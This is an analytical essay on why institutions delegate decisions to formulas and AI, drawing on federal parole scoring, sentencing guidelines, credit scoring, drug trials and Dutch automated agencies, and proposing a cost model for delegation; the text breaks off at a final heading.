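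*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) traces people's preference for human judgment to causes such as a desire for control, a belief that experts have unique knowledge, and a tendency to forgive a person's mistake more readily than an algorithm's. These motives are probably common everywhere, so they also can't explain why some officials adopted a formula while others, with similar evidence, did not.

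### Parole, from Burgess to the Salient Factor Score

Parole boards decide whether to release prisoners before their sentences end. In 1928 the Illinois State Board of Parole published the sociologist Ernest Burgess's study of 3,000 men released from three prisons. Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as his offence, age and previous record, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. According to Grove and Meehl, the psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting who would succeed, much worse at predicting who would fail, and undecided about a sizable share of the men.

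Lejins (1962) records in *Parole Prediction* that Illinois began using parole prediction in 1933, and *Selection for Parole* includes an Illinois table built from the records of 4,941 men paroled between 1940 and 1945. The federal parole board had no explicit scoring guidelines until the 1970s. In *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, Harcourt (2003) describes the ideal in the intervening years as individualised punishment, in which officials diagnosed the causes of each person's crime and chose a treatment to match. This ideal gave parole boards wide discretion.

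*Federal Parole Procedures* (Johnson, 1973) reports that the US Board of Parole, which had eight members, held nearly 12,000 hearings in the 1970 fiscal year. The law gave members discretion to release a prisoner if there was a "reasonable probability" that he would obey the law and if his release was compatible with the welfare of society. The board informally estimated that the first two members to read a file disagreed in about 30% of cases.

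Critics had long accused parole boards of leniency, but by around 1970 lawyers were attacking them for lacking clear standards. The law professor Kenneth Culp Davis complained in 1969 that the federal board had never announced any standards for interpreting the statute. In 1971 the board published a list of the factors it considered, but did not say how much each one counted. The list included religion, which Johnson thought raised more questions than it answered.

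The board was also poorly placed to insist on its independence. The law did not require members to have any particular training, they served six-year terms, and some told Johnson that they had to establish their independence again with every new Attorney General. Meanwhile, prisoners were winning more cases against prison and parole agencies. DeGostin and Hoffman, who both worked for the board, write in *Administrative Review of Parole Selection and Revocation Decisions* (1974) that parole agencies often saw review by judges as a threat. They quote with approval the argument that, with regular internal procedures, "allegations of unfair use of correctional power will be much less credible".

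The Administrative Conference recommended reforms, and the board agreed to almost all of them. In October 1972 it began a pilot project at five prisons in the Northeast. DeGostin and Hoffman acknowledge that the project was partly meant to answer the board's critics. Prisoners there received written reasons if they were refused parole and could appeal, and hearing examiners began to use explicit guidelines. A bill that Senator McClellan introduced in January 1973 could have relieved the pressure on the board in another way, by stopping the courts from reviewing its decisions at all.

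The guidelines depended partly on a scoring formula, the Salient Factor Score. Hoffman and Beck (1974), in *Parole Decision-Making*, explain how they built it:

1. Clerks recorded more than 60 facts about each of 902 people who had left federal prisons in the first half of 1970.
2. The researchers counted a release as successful if, within two years, the person had no new sentence of 60 days or more, no return to prison for breaking parole rules and no outstanding warrant for absconding.
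3. They found the facts that predicted success, then discarded some. Arrests that had not led to a conviction were predictive, for instance, but the researchers thought it unethical to use them.
4. They kept nine items, including previous convictions, age when first imprisoned, drug history and recent employment. Two items were worth up to two points each and the rest one point, for a maximum of 11.
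5. They tested the score on 1,581 other people released in 1970. Of those who scored 0 to 3, 55% succeeded, compared with 91% of those who scored 9 to 11.

The correlation between the score and success in the test group was 0.28, out of a possible maximum of about 0.75. Hoffman and Beck compared the result to a weather forecast, which can't predict for certain whether it will rain today but may still help you decide whether to take an umbrella.

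They chose Burgess's method of adding up roughly equal points because more sophisticated statistics had done no better on new cases, and staff were less likely to make mistakes in a simple sum. The technique the board adopted in 1973 was much the same as the one Illinois had published in 1928, so better accuracy is a poor explanation for the timing. The legal attacks came shortly before the change, which fits Porter's argument about distrust, but so did a federal research grant and computers that could sort through thousands of records. The number of hearings also gave the board a practical reason to want a quicker method.

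Examiners combined the score with a rating of how serious the offence was, and a grid gave the usual time in prison. In 1975 a car thief with a very good score could expect 12 to 16 months, while an extortionist with a poor score could expect 55 to 65. Examiners could go outside the range, or replace the score with their own clinical judgment, if they explained why in writing. Decisions within the range did not need the same explanation, so it was easier to follow the grid than to depart from it.

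*Federal Parole Guidelines* (Hoffman, 1975) reports that 16.2% of decisions at 5,993 initial hearings fell outside the guidelines. This figure probably understates how often examiners disagreed with the guidelines, because the board counted a decision as inside them whenever the prisoner's sentence left it no choice. Examiners also kept some discretion in rating the seriousness of the offense and in choosing a release date within the range. Even so, the guidelines determined far more of the outcome than the 1971 list of factors had.

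Board members could still override the guidelines, and much of the recorded resistance came from prisoners. In *Wiley v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), a prisoner argued that the guidelines were inconsistent with the statute. Hoffman lists the case among the unsuccessful challenges. According to *Bailey v. Holley*, a federal appeals court ruled in March 1974 that the board had to give reasons for refusing parole. The board already had a standard format for them, and one judge wrote of a refusal in this format that the prisoner "could hardly ask for a more objective and informative evaluation". A distrusted agency would want such praise, but Hoffman had an interest in reporting it because he directed the board's research and helped design the system.

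The guidelines satisfied several judges, but they didn't protect the board from Congress for long. Congress reorganised it as the US Parole Commission in 1976, after what GAO's *Federal Parole Practices* calls continued criticism, and later discussed whether to abolish federal parole. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the guidelines were unclear, that this had contributed to numerous wrong decisions, and that the commission had no programme to train examiners in using them. In 1984 Congress voted to end parole for future federal offenders.

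### Federal judges and the sentencing guidelines

The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which ended federal parole, also restricted judges. Until then a federal judge could usually choose any sentence up to a high maximum and did not have to explain the choice. In 1973 Marvin Frankel, a federal judge, attacked this freedom in an influential book, *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order*. The 1984 act created a commission to write sentencing guidelines, which took effect in November 1987.

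The guidelines use a grid with 43 levels of offence and six categories of criminal history. A judge works out the row and column, and the cell gives a sentencing range in months. Harcourt treats parole prediction and these guidelines as stages in one development, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* compares the criminal-history categories with the parole board's score. But the parole score was meant to predict new offences, and researchers could test whether it did. The sentencing grid was meant mainly to make judges treat similar offenders alike, and there is no agreed measure of a correct sentence.

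More than 200 federal judges held the sentencing guidelines unconstitutional before the Supreme Court upheld the system in 1989. Judges could depart from a sentencing range only for limited reasons, and Congress narrowed those reasons further in 2003.

In January 2005, in *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court held that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because they required judges to raise sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The Court therefore made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate the range and consider it, but they can choose a different sentence if they explain it, and since 2007 appeal courts have had to give that choice considerable deference.

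Low standing does not easily explain why a profession loses its discretion. Federal judges have lifetime appointments and great prestige, yet they lost most of their discretion over sentences for 17 years. Congress had the power to write sentencing law and a reason to use it. Judges then recovered much of their discretion through a constitutional argument about juries, which was unrelated to whether the grid produced better sentences. Their position did help them, because they could issue a ruling that restored their own powers, which the parole board could hardly have done.

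### Consumer credit before and after 1974

Lenders began to use scoring formulas without much pressure from outside. In the first half of the twentieth century, a loan officer typically interviewed an applicant and judged his character as well as his income. Bill Fair, an engineer, and Earl Isaac, a mathematician, founded a company to sell scoring systems in 1956, and finance companies, department stores and credit-card issuers became customers over the next two decades. These lenders had to decide on many small loans. An interview that cost a few dollars could use up much of the profit on a store card, while a clerk could add up points from a form in minutes.

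Lenders could also see fairly quickly whether a formula worked, since borrowers either repaid or defaulted. The evidence was incomplete because lenders never learned whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Still, a lender that compared two methods on its own loans had a direct financial interest in choosing the more accurate one, while a parole board had no comparable financial interest.

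Women's organisations then drew attention to how lenders used their judgment. Some lenders refused to count a wife's full income, or required a husband's signature even when the woman could repay the loan on her own. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex or marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds. The 1976 changes also gave rejected applicants the right to know the specific reasons for their rejection.

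The law didn't require lenders to use formulas, and it outlawed some existing ones that awarded points for being married. But the Federal Reserve's regulations gave formulas an advantage, since lenders could use an applicant's age more freely in a "demonstrably and statistically sound" system than in a judgmental one. A lender could also defend a list of points more easily than a loan officer's impression. Scoring continued to spread, first through credit cards and other small loans, then to mortgages after the two large government-sponsored mortgage companies endorsed credit scores in 1995.

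Loan officers had no licensing body or legal privilege with which to resist, and their employers controlled lending decisions. An employer that wanted to save money could take those decisions away from them. Cost and competition therefore explain the start of credit scoring better than distrust does. Outside scrutiny may have sped up its spread after 1974, but computers were also becoming cheaper in those years, so the two effects are hard to separate.

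### Drugs and diagnosis

According to Surfing Complexity's summary of Porter's account, both outcomes occurred within medicine. Regulators had enough power to impose objective measures on new drugs, while doctors kept their personal judgment in diagnosis.

In the United States, a poisonous liquid medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. They did not have to show that the drugs worked, and could support their claims with the opinions of doctors who had tried them on their patients. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required evidence of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The American Medical Association opposed letting a government agency judge effectiveness, because it thought practising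 doctors should decide which drugs worked.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came to rely on controlled trials. Researchers compare patients who receive a drug with similar patients who don't, and use statistics to judge whether chance could explain the difference. An experienced doctor's belief that a drug helps is no longer enough to get it approved. FDA staff still use judgment about side effects and borderline results, so a trial statistic doesn't determine approval as mechanically as a credit score can determine a loan decision.

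Once a drug is on the market, a doctor decides who has the disease and who should take the drug, and may generally prescribe it for a purpose the agency never approved. Accuracy doesn't explain this division, because Grove and Meehl found no field in which experts reliably beat formulas, and their collection included medical diagnosis, prognosis and the choice of treatment. They also describe physicians who examine people for life-insurance companies. The physician supplies facts and a recommendation, but if the recommendation conflicts with strong actuarial evidence, the company follows the evidence. That physician may be as skilled as a colleague in a hospital, but the company makes the decision and loses money if it is wrong.

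The two medical decisions also differed in who demanded proof. Drug companies had a financial interest in exaggerating their claims, a disaster had made drug approval a national issue, and one agency could block any sale. Doctors made diagnoses in thousands of private consultations, and most patients trusted their doctors. Patients could sue over bad mistakes, but courts usually judged doctors by what other doctors would have done, so the profession largely set its own standard. Schoolteachers, by comparison, opposed standardised tests but, according to Surfing Complexity, lacked the power to stop them.

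### What happened when predictive tools reached police and courts

Official histories can exaggerate how much a formula changed, because they record the rule more fully than the daily work. For *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin did ethnographic fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court, observing people at work and talking to them about it. This let them compare how tools fared at different stages of criminal justice.

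Supporters in both places argued in similar terms that predictive tools were more objective and more efficient than discretionary judgment. The distrusted officials Porter describes could have argued from objectivity, and a lender in 1960 could have argued from efficiency. Because the supporters used both arguments together, we can't tell from their statements which one motivated them.

Police officers and legal professionals resented the tools, partly because they feared losing skills and being watched more closely by managers. Some stalled, and some obscured the data the tools needed. Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive tools moved discretion to less visible parts of the organisations rather than removing it. Observing two workplaces can't establish how common this is, but it can reveal resistance that counting purchases would miss.

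The appearance of objectivity also has political uses. Harcourt (2015), in *Risk as a Proxy for Race*, argues that risk tools protect politicians who want to release prisoners and relieve decision-makers of responsibility, though he thinks the harm to racial justice outweighs these advantages. Brayne, in the University of Texas at Austin's *How Bias Sneaks into Big-Data Policing*, says police data is dangerous because its apparent objectivity makes people forget the human choices behind the numbers.

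### Coding the cases

The table below compares six decisions. Outside scrutiny is high if courts, legislators or organised critics were attacking that kind of decision before the formula or statistical rule took over. A profession is strong if its members could claim the right to make the decision, either by law or because the public widely respected them. The codes are judgments, and another reader might change several of them.

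| Decision | Outside scrutiny beforehand | Strength of the profession | Measured accuracy of the formula or statistics | Cost pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal parole, 1972–73 | High | Weak | Modest; similar tallies matched or beat experts | High | Score and grid set the usual range; written overrides allowed |
| Consumer credit, from the 1950s | Low at first, high by 1974 | Weak | Useful, but tested only on accepted borrowers | High | Formula decides many applications |
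| Federal sentencing, 1987 | High | Strong | No agreed measure | Low | Grid binding until 2005, then advisory |
| Drug approval, 1962 | High | Strong | Trials more reliable than doctors' impressions | Low, as trials added cost | Trial statistics required; regulators keep some judgment |
| Medical diagnosis | Low | Strong | Usually equal to experts or better | Low | Doctors decide |
| Psychologists' predictions, after 1954 | Low | Moderate | Usually equal to experts or better | Low | Most practitioners keep their judgment |

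Federal parole fits the weak-legitimacy explanation best, because a board with little independence adopted an old formula soon after courts and lawyers began to attack its discretion. *Evaluation Diagnosis and Prediction in Parole Decision Making* describes guidelines as an important response to complaints that decisions were arbitrary, inconsistent and inaccurate. Diagnosis also fits, though mainly as a case where formulas did not take over. Drug approval fits if the distrusted parties are the companies and the doctors who vouched for them.

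Credit scoring, at least in its early years, does not fit the pattern of outsiders forcing formulas on a profession with low standing. Sentencing fits only halfway, because outsiders forced the change but judges had high standing. Psychologists are harder to place. They had less prestige than doctors or judges, so if standing alone mattered, they should have given way early. But few outsiders had both a reason and the power to make them use formulas. As with the Army engineers, outside scrutiny seems to matter more than a profession's standing. Credit scoring adds a second force, which is the employer's chance to save money.

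Formulas performed about as well as experts, or better, both in fields that adopted them and in fields that didn't, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference well. Accuracy may still be a minimum requirement, since nobody in these cases kept using a formula known to predict badly. It probably mattered more to lenders, who lost money on their own mistakes.

Six cases are too few to support a numerical forecast. If each code is reduced to high or low, high outside scrutiny matches a move to formulas or statistics in five of the six cases, with credit the exception. But a factor with no real influence, assigned by coin toss, would match at least five of six cases 11% of the time. With four such factors, the chance that at least one would match that many is about 37%.

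The evidence is somewhat weaker than this calculation implies. Parole and sentencing shared critics, and ideas passed between them, so they aren't independent cases. All six cases are famous enough for historians to have written about them, and whoever codes them already knows how they ended. They can reasonably support a rough ranking, in which agencies under legal attack and firms with many small decisions hand over decisions before professions that answer mainly to their own members. A researcher would need an unselected list of institutions, which Porter's book also lacks, to attach a probability to that ranking.

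## What else could explain who hands over decisions first?

An agency that courts and legislators attack is often short of staff as well, and many of the people whose cases it decides may be too poor to hire a lawyer. If such a welfare office lets AI decide claims before other agencies do, the criticism is only one possible reason. Credit scoring, for example, began mainly to save money.

The main alternatives to the weak-legitimacy explanation are cost and staff shortages, market competition, fixed rules and digital records, imitation, and a lack of power among the people the decisions are about. A simple sum helps to separate these explanations because they affect different parts of it.

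### When delegation is cheaper

Let *C* be the cost of making one decision, *e* the share of decisions that are wrong, and *L* the loss that each error brings the institution, for example through an appeal, a lawsuit or a hostile hearing. On average, a decision then costs the institution *C + e × L*. An institution that wants to keep this sum low delegates when:

*C(AI) + e(AI) × L(AI) < C(human) + e(human) × L(human)*

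Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, derive a more general version, which compares direct cost plus weighted risk for a person and for an AI system. They divide the AI's risk into reliability, compliance and reputation, so a system that is cheap to run can still have the higher total. In the basic version, the whole task goes to whichever has the lower total, so a small change in cost can cause an abrupt switch. They present this as the cheapest choice under their assumptions, not as a forecast of what organisations will do.

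In the invented example below, a human review costs $50 and is wrong 8% of the time, while an AI decision costs $2 and is wrong 12% of the time.

| Invented loss per error | Human total | AI total | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 50 + 16 = $66 | 2 + 24 = $26 | AI |
| $1,200 | 50 + 96 = $146 | 2 + 144 = $146 | Equal |
| $2,000 | 50 + 160 = $210 | 2 + 240 = $242 | Human |
| $3,000 if a human errs, $2,000 if AI does | 50 + 240 = $290 | 2 + 240 = $242 | AI |

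AI saves $48 on each decision but makes four more errors in every 100, so the total costs are equal when 0.04 × *L* = 48, where *L* is the loss from each error. This gives *L* = $1,200. If an error costs less than that, the institution delegates, even though the AI is less accurate.

The last row shows the effect of weak legitimacy. Suppose outsiders treat an official's mistake as favouritism and a machine's as a technical fault, so a human error costs the institution 50% more than an AI error. The AI also makes 50% more errors, so expected error costs are the same for both, and AI is $48 cheaper however high the stakes are. A smaller difference in blame would also make delegation cheaper. If an AI error costs $2,000, a human error only has to cost more than $2,400. Experiments can test whether people do blame officials more for their own errors than for a machine's.

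*L* includes only the losses that reach the institution. A claimant who wrongly loses a pension may also lose a home, but the agency may lose nothing if the claimant never appeals. The condition can therefore help to predict what an institution will do, but not to decide what it should do. Distrusted officials may also have to defend their correct decisions. The condition leaves out this cost, which belongs in *C(human)* and would favour delegation further.

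### Costs, caseloads and missing staff

The sociologist Max Weber thought that bureaucracy spread because it was technically superior to other ways of organising work, much as machines are to production by hand. *Digital Weberianism* (Muellerleile and Robertson, 2017) applies his account to digital administration. If efficiency is the main motive, an agency buys AI because *C(AI)* is low or *C(human)* is high, and the agency's critics have little influence on the decision.

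A staff shortage raises *C(human)* even if wages stay the same, because *C(human)* includes the months a claimant waits for an examiner and the complaints that follow. Limited staff was one of the stated reasons for the Social Security Administration's AI tools.

Caseload also matters, because an AI system costs money to set up. Suppose the system in the $200 row costs $1 million to install. It saves $40 per decision, so it pays for itself after 25,000 decisions. An agency with 2.2 million claims a year would reach that number in about four days, while a town that issues 500 building permits a year would need 50 years. A supplier that sells the same system to many towns can spread the cost among them, but large agencies would still tend to hand over decisions first, regardless of what people thought of their officials.

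Staff shortages can also happen because leaders expect automation. An essay on AI and bureaucracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute recounts asking someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US government, whether firing many expert employees would harm national security. The person replied that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. The essay treats such beliefs as one of many causes of the cuts. Still, a researcher who finds that an agency lost staff and then delegated decisions to AI can't assume that the shortage was the original cause. Shortages that began for unrelated reasons, such as a wave of retirements, are better evidence that losing staff leads to delegation.

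### Competition between firms

Competition can push institutions to hand over decisions without changing any of the terms in the condition, because it makes ignoring those terms costly. An agency with no rivals can keep paying $66 for a decision it could get for $26, but an insurer that does this has to charge more than its competitors or accept lower profits.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect this pressure to move a great deal of authority to AI. They argue that companies that keep strict human oversight would probably fall behind those that give it up, and might eventually be unable to compete. Employers also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but face few equivalent costs for AI. Firms that expect to automate a task have less reason to train anyone to do it. *C(human)* and *e(human)* may then rise after the first round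 of delegation, which would make the next round easier to justify.

This argument is mostly reasoning about incentives, with little data on which firms have delegated. The lenders who adopted scoring formulas are better evidence, since they had to compete for customers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that Kulveit and colleagues and similar writers assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption matters a great deal for whether people eventually lose control of the economy, but less for who delegates first, because a firm can undercut its rivals with the AI it already has.

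Competition is a weaker explanation for public agencies. Kulveit and colleagues point to rivalry between states, which could well speed up military uses of AI, but foreign governments gain little when the United States is slow to review disability claims. They also suggest that rulers may prefer AI to officials because an AI they can control doesn't build an independent power base or challenge orders out of personal conviction. This motive comes from leaders' distrust of their own staff, so even an agency with an excellent public reputation might delegate decisions because of it.

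A researcher could test the competition explanation by comparing insurers that handle the same type of claim in different markets. If competition matters, insurers with many rivals should delegate before those with few. Comparing insurers with public agencies would be less informative, because they also face different critics, budgets and laws.

### Rules and records that a computer can use

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how two Dutch agencies reached the appeals-only arrangement decades ago with ordinary software.

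Officials in the student grants department once decided for themselves who was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept bad accounts, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

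The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first mainly to store information and print letters. Standard letters required standard types of decision, which in turn required standard information about each student, so each step the department automated forced it to formalise the step before. By the early 1980s officials could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they accepted it. After a 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student formally objected.

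Speeding fines changed much more suddenly. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine, and a judge could ask whether the driver had a good reason to hurry. That year the Netherlands moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced a large computer system to handle them. Cameras photographed number plates, and the system sent fixed fines without human involvement. Drivers who could prove that a road sign had been missing no longer got a reduction. At first the penalty notice did not even give the collection agency's telephone number.

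Bovens and Zouridis identify several conditions that favour such a change. A law with an if/then structure is easier to turn into software than one that only lists interests for an official to weigh. Large, centralised organisations with many similar cases have more to gain. But they argue that legal experts and system designers must also form a dominant coalition, supported by managers who care about efficiency. They limit their argument to agencies that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and leave open whether it extends to teaching, nursing and policing.

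In the sum, fixed rules and digital records lower *C(AI)*, and they also lower *e(AI)* if an error means a departure from the rule. The student grants case fits poorly with the weak-legitimacy explanation, because Bovens and Zouridis attribute the change to more applicants and the momentum of computerisation, and don't describe outsiders attacking the officials' judgment. However, they were not testing for distrust, and the department may have been criticised for refusing grants to students with cars.

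Their cases also show how hard it is to establish whether fixed rules or automation came first. The 1986 law confirmed changes that computers had already brought about, and the 1990 law arrived together with its computer system. A researcher who looked only at the laws in force in 1991 might conclude that fixed rules had led to automation and miss the effect in the other direction.

Language models should weaken this explanation, since they can read a doctor's letter that the Dutch computers could not have used. If the format of the records was the main obstacle, offices with messy files should now be catching up with those that have tidy databases. The obstacle may last longer where officials have to weigh goals that share no common measure. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of the Work Projects Administration, an American jobs agency of the 1930s and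 1940s, which had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. An official can ask a language model to balance such goals, but nobody has a general way to measure how well it does so.

Nobody can give *e* a value for a decision like that. An institution may still delegate it, as the federal sentencing grid showed, and an agency under pressure may find it convenient that critics can't prove an error.

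### People with little power to object

An institution faces few consequences for its errors if the people they harm can't fight back. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks argues that governments direct their most invasive and punitive automated systems at the poor. She describes how Indiana denied one million applications for healthcare, food stamps and cash benefits in three years because a new computer system treated any mistake as a "failure to cooperate". In Los Angeles, an algorithm ranked tens of thousands of homeless people by vulnerability to decide who should get scarce housing.

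She had made a similar argument about surveillance a few years earlier, in an article advising anyone who wanted to predict its future to ask poor communities. Michigan Radio (2014) reports that one woman she interviewed liked the electronic cards that replaced paper food stamps, but not that social services used them as "a tracking device".

This could happen even if no one intends to treat poor people worse. To use invented figures, an agency might lose $200 when it wrongs someone who cannot afford a lawyer and $2,000 when it wrongs someone who can. With the same software and the same error rates, the cheapest policy is to let AI decide about the poorer person and have an official decide about the richer one.

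People can fail to complain for reasons other than poverty. Duke University (2026) points out that patients and their families are often the first to notice harm in hospitals, but clinical AI tools are largely invisible to them. A well-off patient who doesn't know that software was used in a decision can't report its mistake, so *L(AI)* may be low for reasons unrelated to money.

Porter emphasises that the Army engineers faced powerful critics, whereas Eubanks emphasises that Indiana's applicants had too little power to penalise the state for its errors. Both conditions can hold in one welfare office, if legislators suspect its staff of being too generous and its claimants have no influence. It is therefore hard to tell the two explanations apart using welfare cases, although these supply much of the evidence for both.

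Eubanks also chose to study programmes for poor people, so her cases can't show how often similar systems reached richer people first. Dutch drivers who sped past a camera in the 1990s got an automatic fine whatever they earned, and American lenders scored customers who could afford department-store credit. Institutions may delegate decisions sooner when the people affected lack power, but they have also delegated when those people didn't. A better test would be to follow one agency that uses the same system for several groups, and see whether it removes human review first for those who appeal least.

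### Copying other organisations

Officials may also adopt AI because their counterparts elsewhere have. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) describes three ways in which organisations in the same field become alike. The state or funders may coerce them, they may copy others when they are uncertain, and their professional staff may share the same training and standards. Copying should be more common when goals are unclear and technology is poorly understood, and both conditions describe AI in government fairly well.

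DiMaggio and Powell had watched consultants work at WNET, a New York public television station struggling with federal budget cuts. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, recounts that the consultants recommended a more top-down structure to make the station seem modern, and it ended up looking like any other broadcaster. The station was also under pressure not to upset its critics in Washington. This part of the story resembles Porter's, since an exposed institution changed how it worked to satisfy outsiders. But Porter's engineers chose calculation because it looked impersonal, whereas an imitator would just as readily copy a panel of human experts if its peers were setting up such panels.

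Copying can lower *L(AI)*, because an official whose system fails can say that every other state uses it. An official without a good estimate of *e(AI)* may also take other agencies' choices as evidence that *e(AI)* is low.

The best evidence comes from a much older reform. Between 1880 and 1935, American cities adopted civil service rules, which replaced political appointments with formal hiring procedures. Tolbert and Zucker found that where the change was gradual, a city's own characteristics predicted whether it adopted the rules early, but stopped predicting adoption once people had come to see the rules as the proper way to run a city.

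Imitation can't explain who goes first, since the first adopter has nobody to copy, but it can obscure why the early adopters delegated. If a researcher groups together every agency that delegated over ten years, the late imitators may outnumber the early adopters, and weak legitimacy may seem irrelevant even if all of the early adopters were under attack. Researchers have to record when each institution delegated and analyse the early adopters separately.

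### Why high stakes may slow everyone down

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any institution will hand over important decisions quickly. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, describes about 50 cases in which machine learning was used to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, including predictions of criminal risk and child maltreatment. Most used regression and other simple statistical techniques that were decades old, and none used modern methods such as transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots.

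They think safety is a major reason for this lag, because complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. When the health-software company Epic tested its tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the tool seemed very accurate. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs in testing was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting the doctor's own diagnosis.

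A buyer can badly underestimate the AI's error rate, *e(AI)*, and this matters much more when the loss per error, *L*, is high. Suppose the AI in the invented example turns out to be wrong 30% of the time instead of 12%. At a loss of $200 per error, the AI costs $62 per decision, still slightly less than a human. At $2,000 per error, it costs $602, nearly three times as much as a human. A cautious institution would want far more testing before it delegated decisions with the higher loss.

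Yet the list of 50 uses shows that institutions were slow to adopt complex models, not that they were slow to delegate. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that these uses have proliferated. A court or insurer could have delegated most of a decision to a simple score years ago and never replaced that score with a complex model.

They also expect regulation to slow high-stakes uses, citing the Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices. But Stanford Medicine (2025) notes that the agency's authority doesn't cover administrative software or many systems that support clinical decisions. A program that decides whether to pay for a treatment could affect a patient's health without the agency's review. So regulation is likely to slow delegation and also shift some of it to less regulated decisions.

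High stakes also favour human decision-makers only while the AI makes more errors than they do, or while nobody is sure that it makes fewer. If the AI's error rate fell to 7% and each error lost $2,000, it would cost $142 per decision, against $210 for a human. Higher stakes would then increase the AI's cost advantage. The human would remain cheaper only if each AI error cost the institution at least about one and a half times as much as a human one. As AI improves, how soon an institution hands over decisions may therefore depend less on accuracy and more on whom outsiders blame for errors.

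In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's effects will be slow even if its capabilities continue to advance rapidly, because organisations and laws take a long time to change. They compare AI to air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. The condition leaves out these obstacles, which may lead an institution to keep human decision-makers for years after AI has become cheaper. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor use this to understate AI's eventual impact.

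Their argument is mainly about the overall speed of adoption. Even if it is correct, weak legitimacy can still explain the order in which institutions delegate, as long as some move earlier than others.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

A fair test needs otherwise similar institutions that differ in one respect. For example, two state benefit agencies might have the same supplier, caseload and staffing, but only one has recently lost a lawsuit over biased examiners. If that agency delegates first, distrust is a more plausible cause than cost. Another test is whether an agency delegates when the savings are tiny. In the last row of the invented example, delegation is worthwhile as long as an AI decision costs less than $50, so a distrusted agency might delegate even if it saved almost nothing, while an agency that only wanted to cut costs would have little reason to.

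The predictions below concern institutions that make the same kind of decision and have access to the same AI, except where the table compares decisions within one agency.

| Explanation | Where it enters the condition | Distinguishing prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak legitimacy | Raises *L(human)* relative to *L(AI)*, and the cost of defending human decisions | Agencies delegate soon after lawsuits or hostile hearings about their officials' judgment, even if they save little money | Agencies under attack delegate no earlier than similar agencies that are not |
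| Cost and staff shortage | Raises *C(human)* or lowers *C(AI)* | Delegation follows retirements, hiring freezes and backlogs, and slows when an agency can hire again | Well-staffed agencies with small savings go first |
| Market competition | Penalises institutions that ignore the condition | Firms in crowded markets delegate before firms with few rivals, and follow quickly when a competitor does | Firms with few rivals delegate just as early |
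| Fixed rules and digital records | Lowers *C(AI)* and *e(AI)* | One agency delegates if/then decisions before open-ended ones, and the gap narrows as language models improve | Open-ended decisions go first, or better models leave the gap unchanged |
| Little power among those decided about | Lowers *L* for both human and AI errors | One agency using one system removes human review first for the groups that appeal least | Groups that often appeal lose human review just as early |
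| Imitation | Lowers *L(AI)* and stands in for evidence about *e(AI)* | Adoption spreads through shared consultants and professional networks, and an institution's own traits stop predicting it | The same traits predict early and late adoption equally well |
| High stakes slow adoption | Makes uncertainty about *e(AI)* expensive and adds obstacles outside the condition | Human decisions persist in high-stakes work for years after AI becomes cheaper and more accurate | High-stakes decisions change hands as quickly as minor ones |

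## Does a decision made by AI protect officials as a published rule did?

Porter's explanation relies on explicit rules that other people can read, repeat and check, which many AI systems lack. The officials he describes defended themselves with such rules, which are the core of what he calls mechanical objectivity. In 1975 a federal prisoner who knew the items in the parole board's score could add up his own points and, if he got a different total, show the board its mistake. Few people can check an AI system's decision this way, so an official who adopts one may not get the same protection.

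Some companies refuse to disclose how their AI systems weigh the facts. Even an agency that has every number in a large model may be unable to turn those numbers into a reason that a claimant could dispute. A language model may also give different answers for the same file, and its answers may change after the supplier updates it.

Variability directly contradicts the claim that anyone who applied the rule would get the same answer. Suppose an agency runs one file through a language model many times, and the model recommends denial in a share *p* of the runs. The chance that any two runs disagree is:

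*2p(1 − p)*

If *p* is 80%, two runs disagree 32% of the time. The US Board of Parole estimated that its members disagreed about as often before it adopted its score. Most files would presumably be clearer than this one, and at a *p* of 99% two runs disagree only 2% of the time. An agency can also avoid visible contradictions by running each file only once, but then nobody learns which files were close.

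### Can anything stand in for a readable rule?

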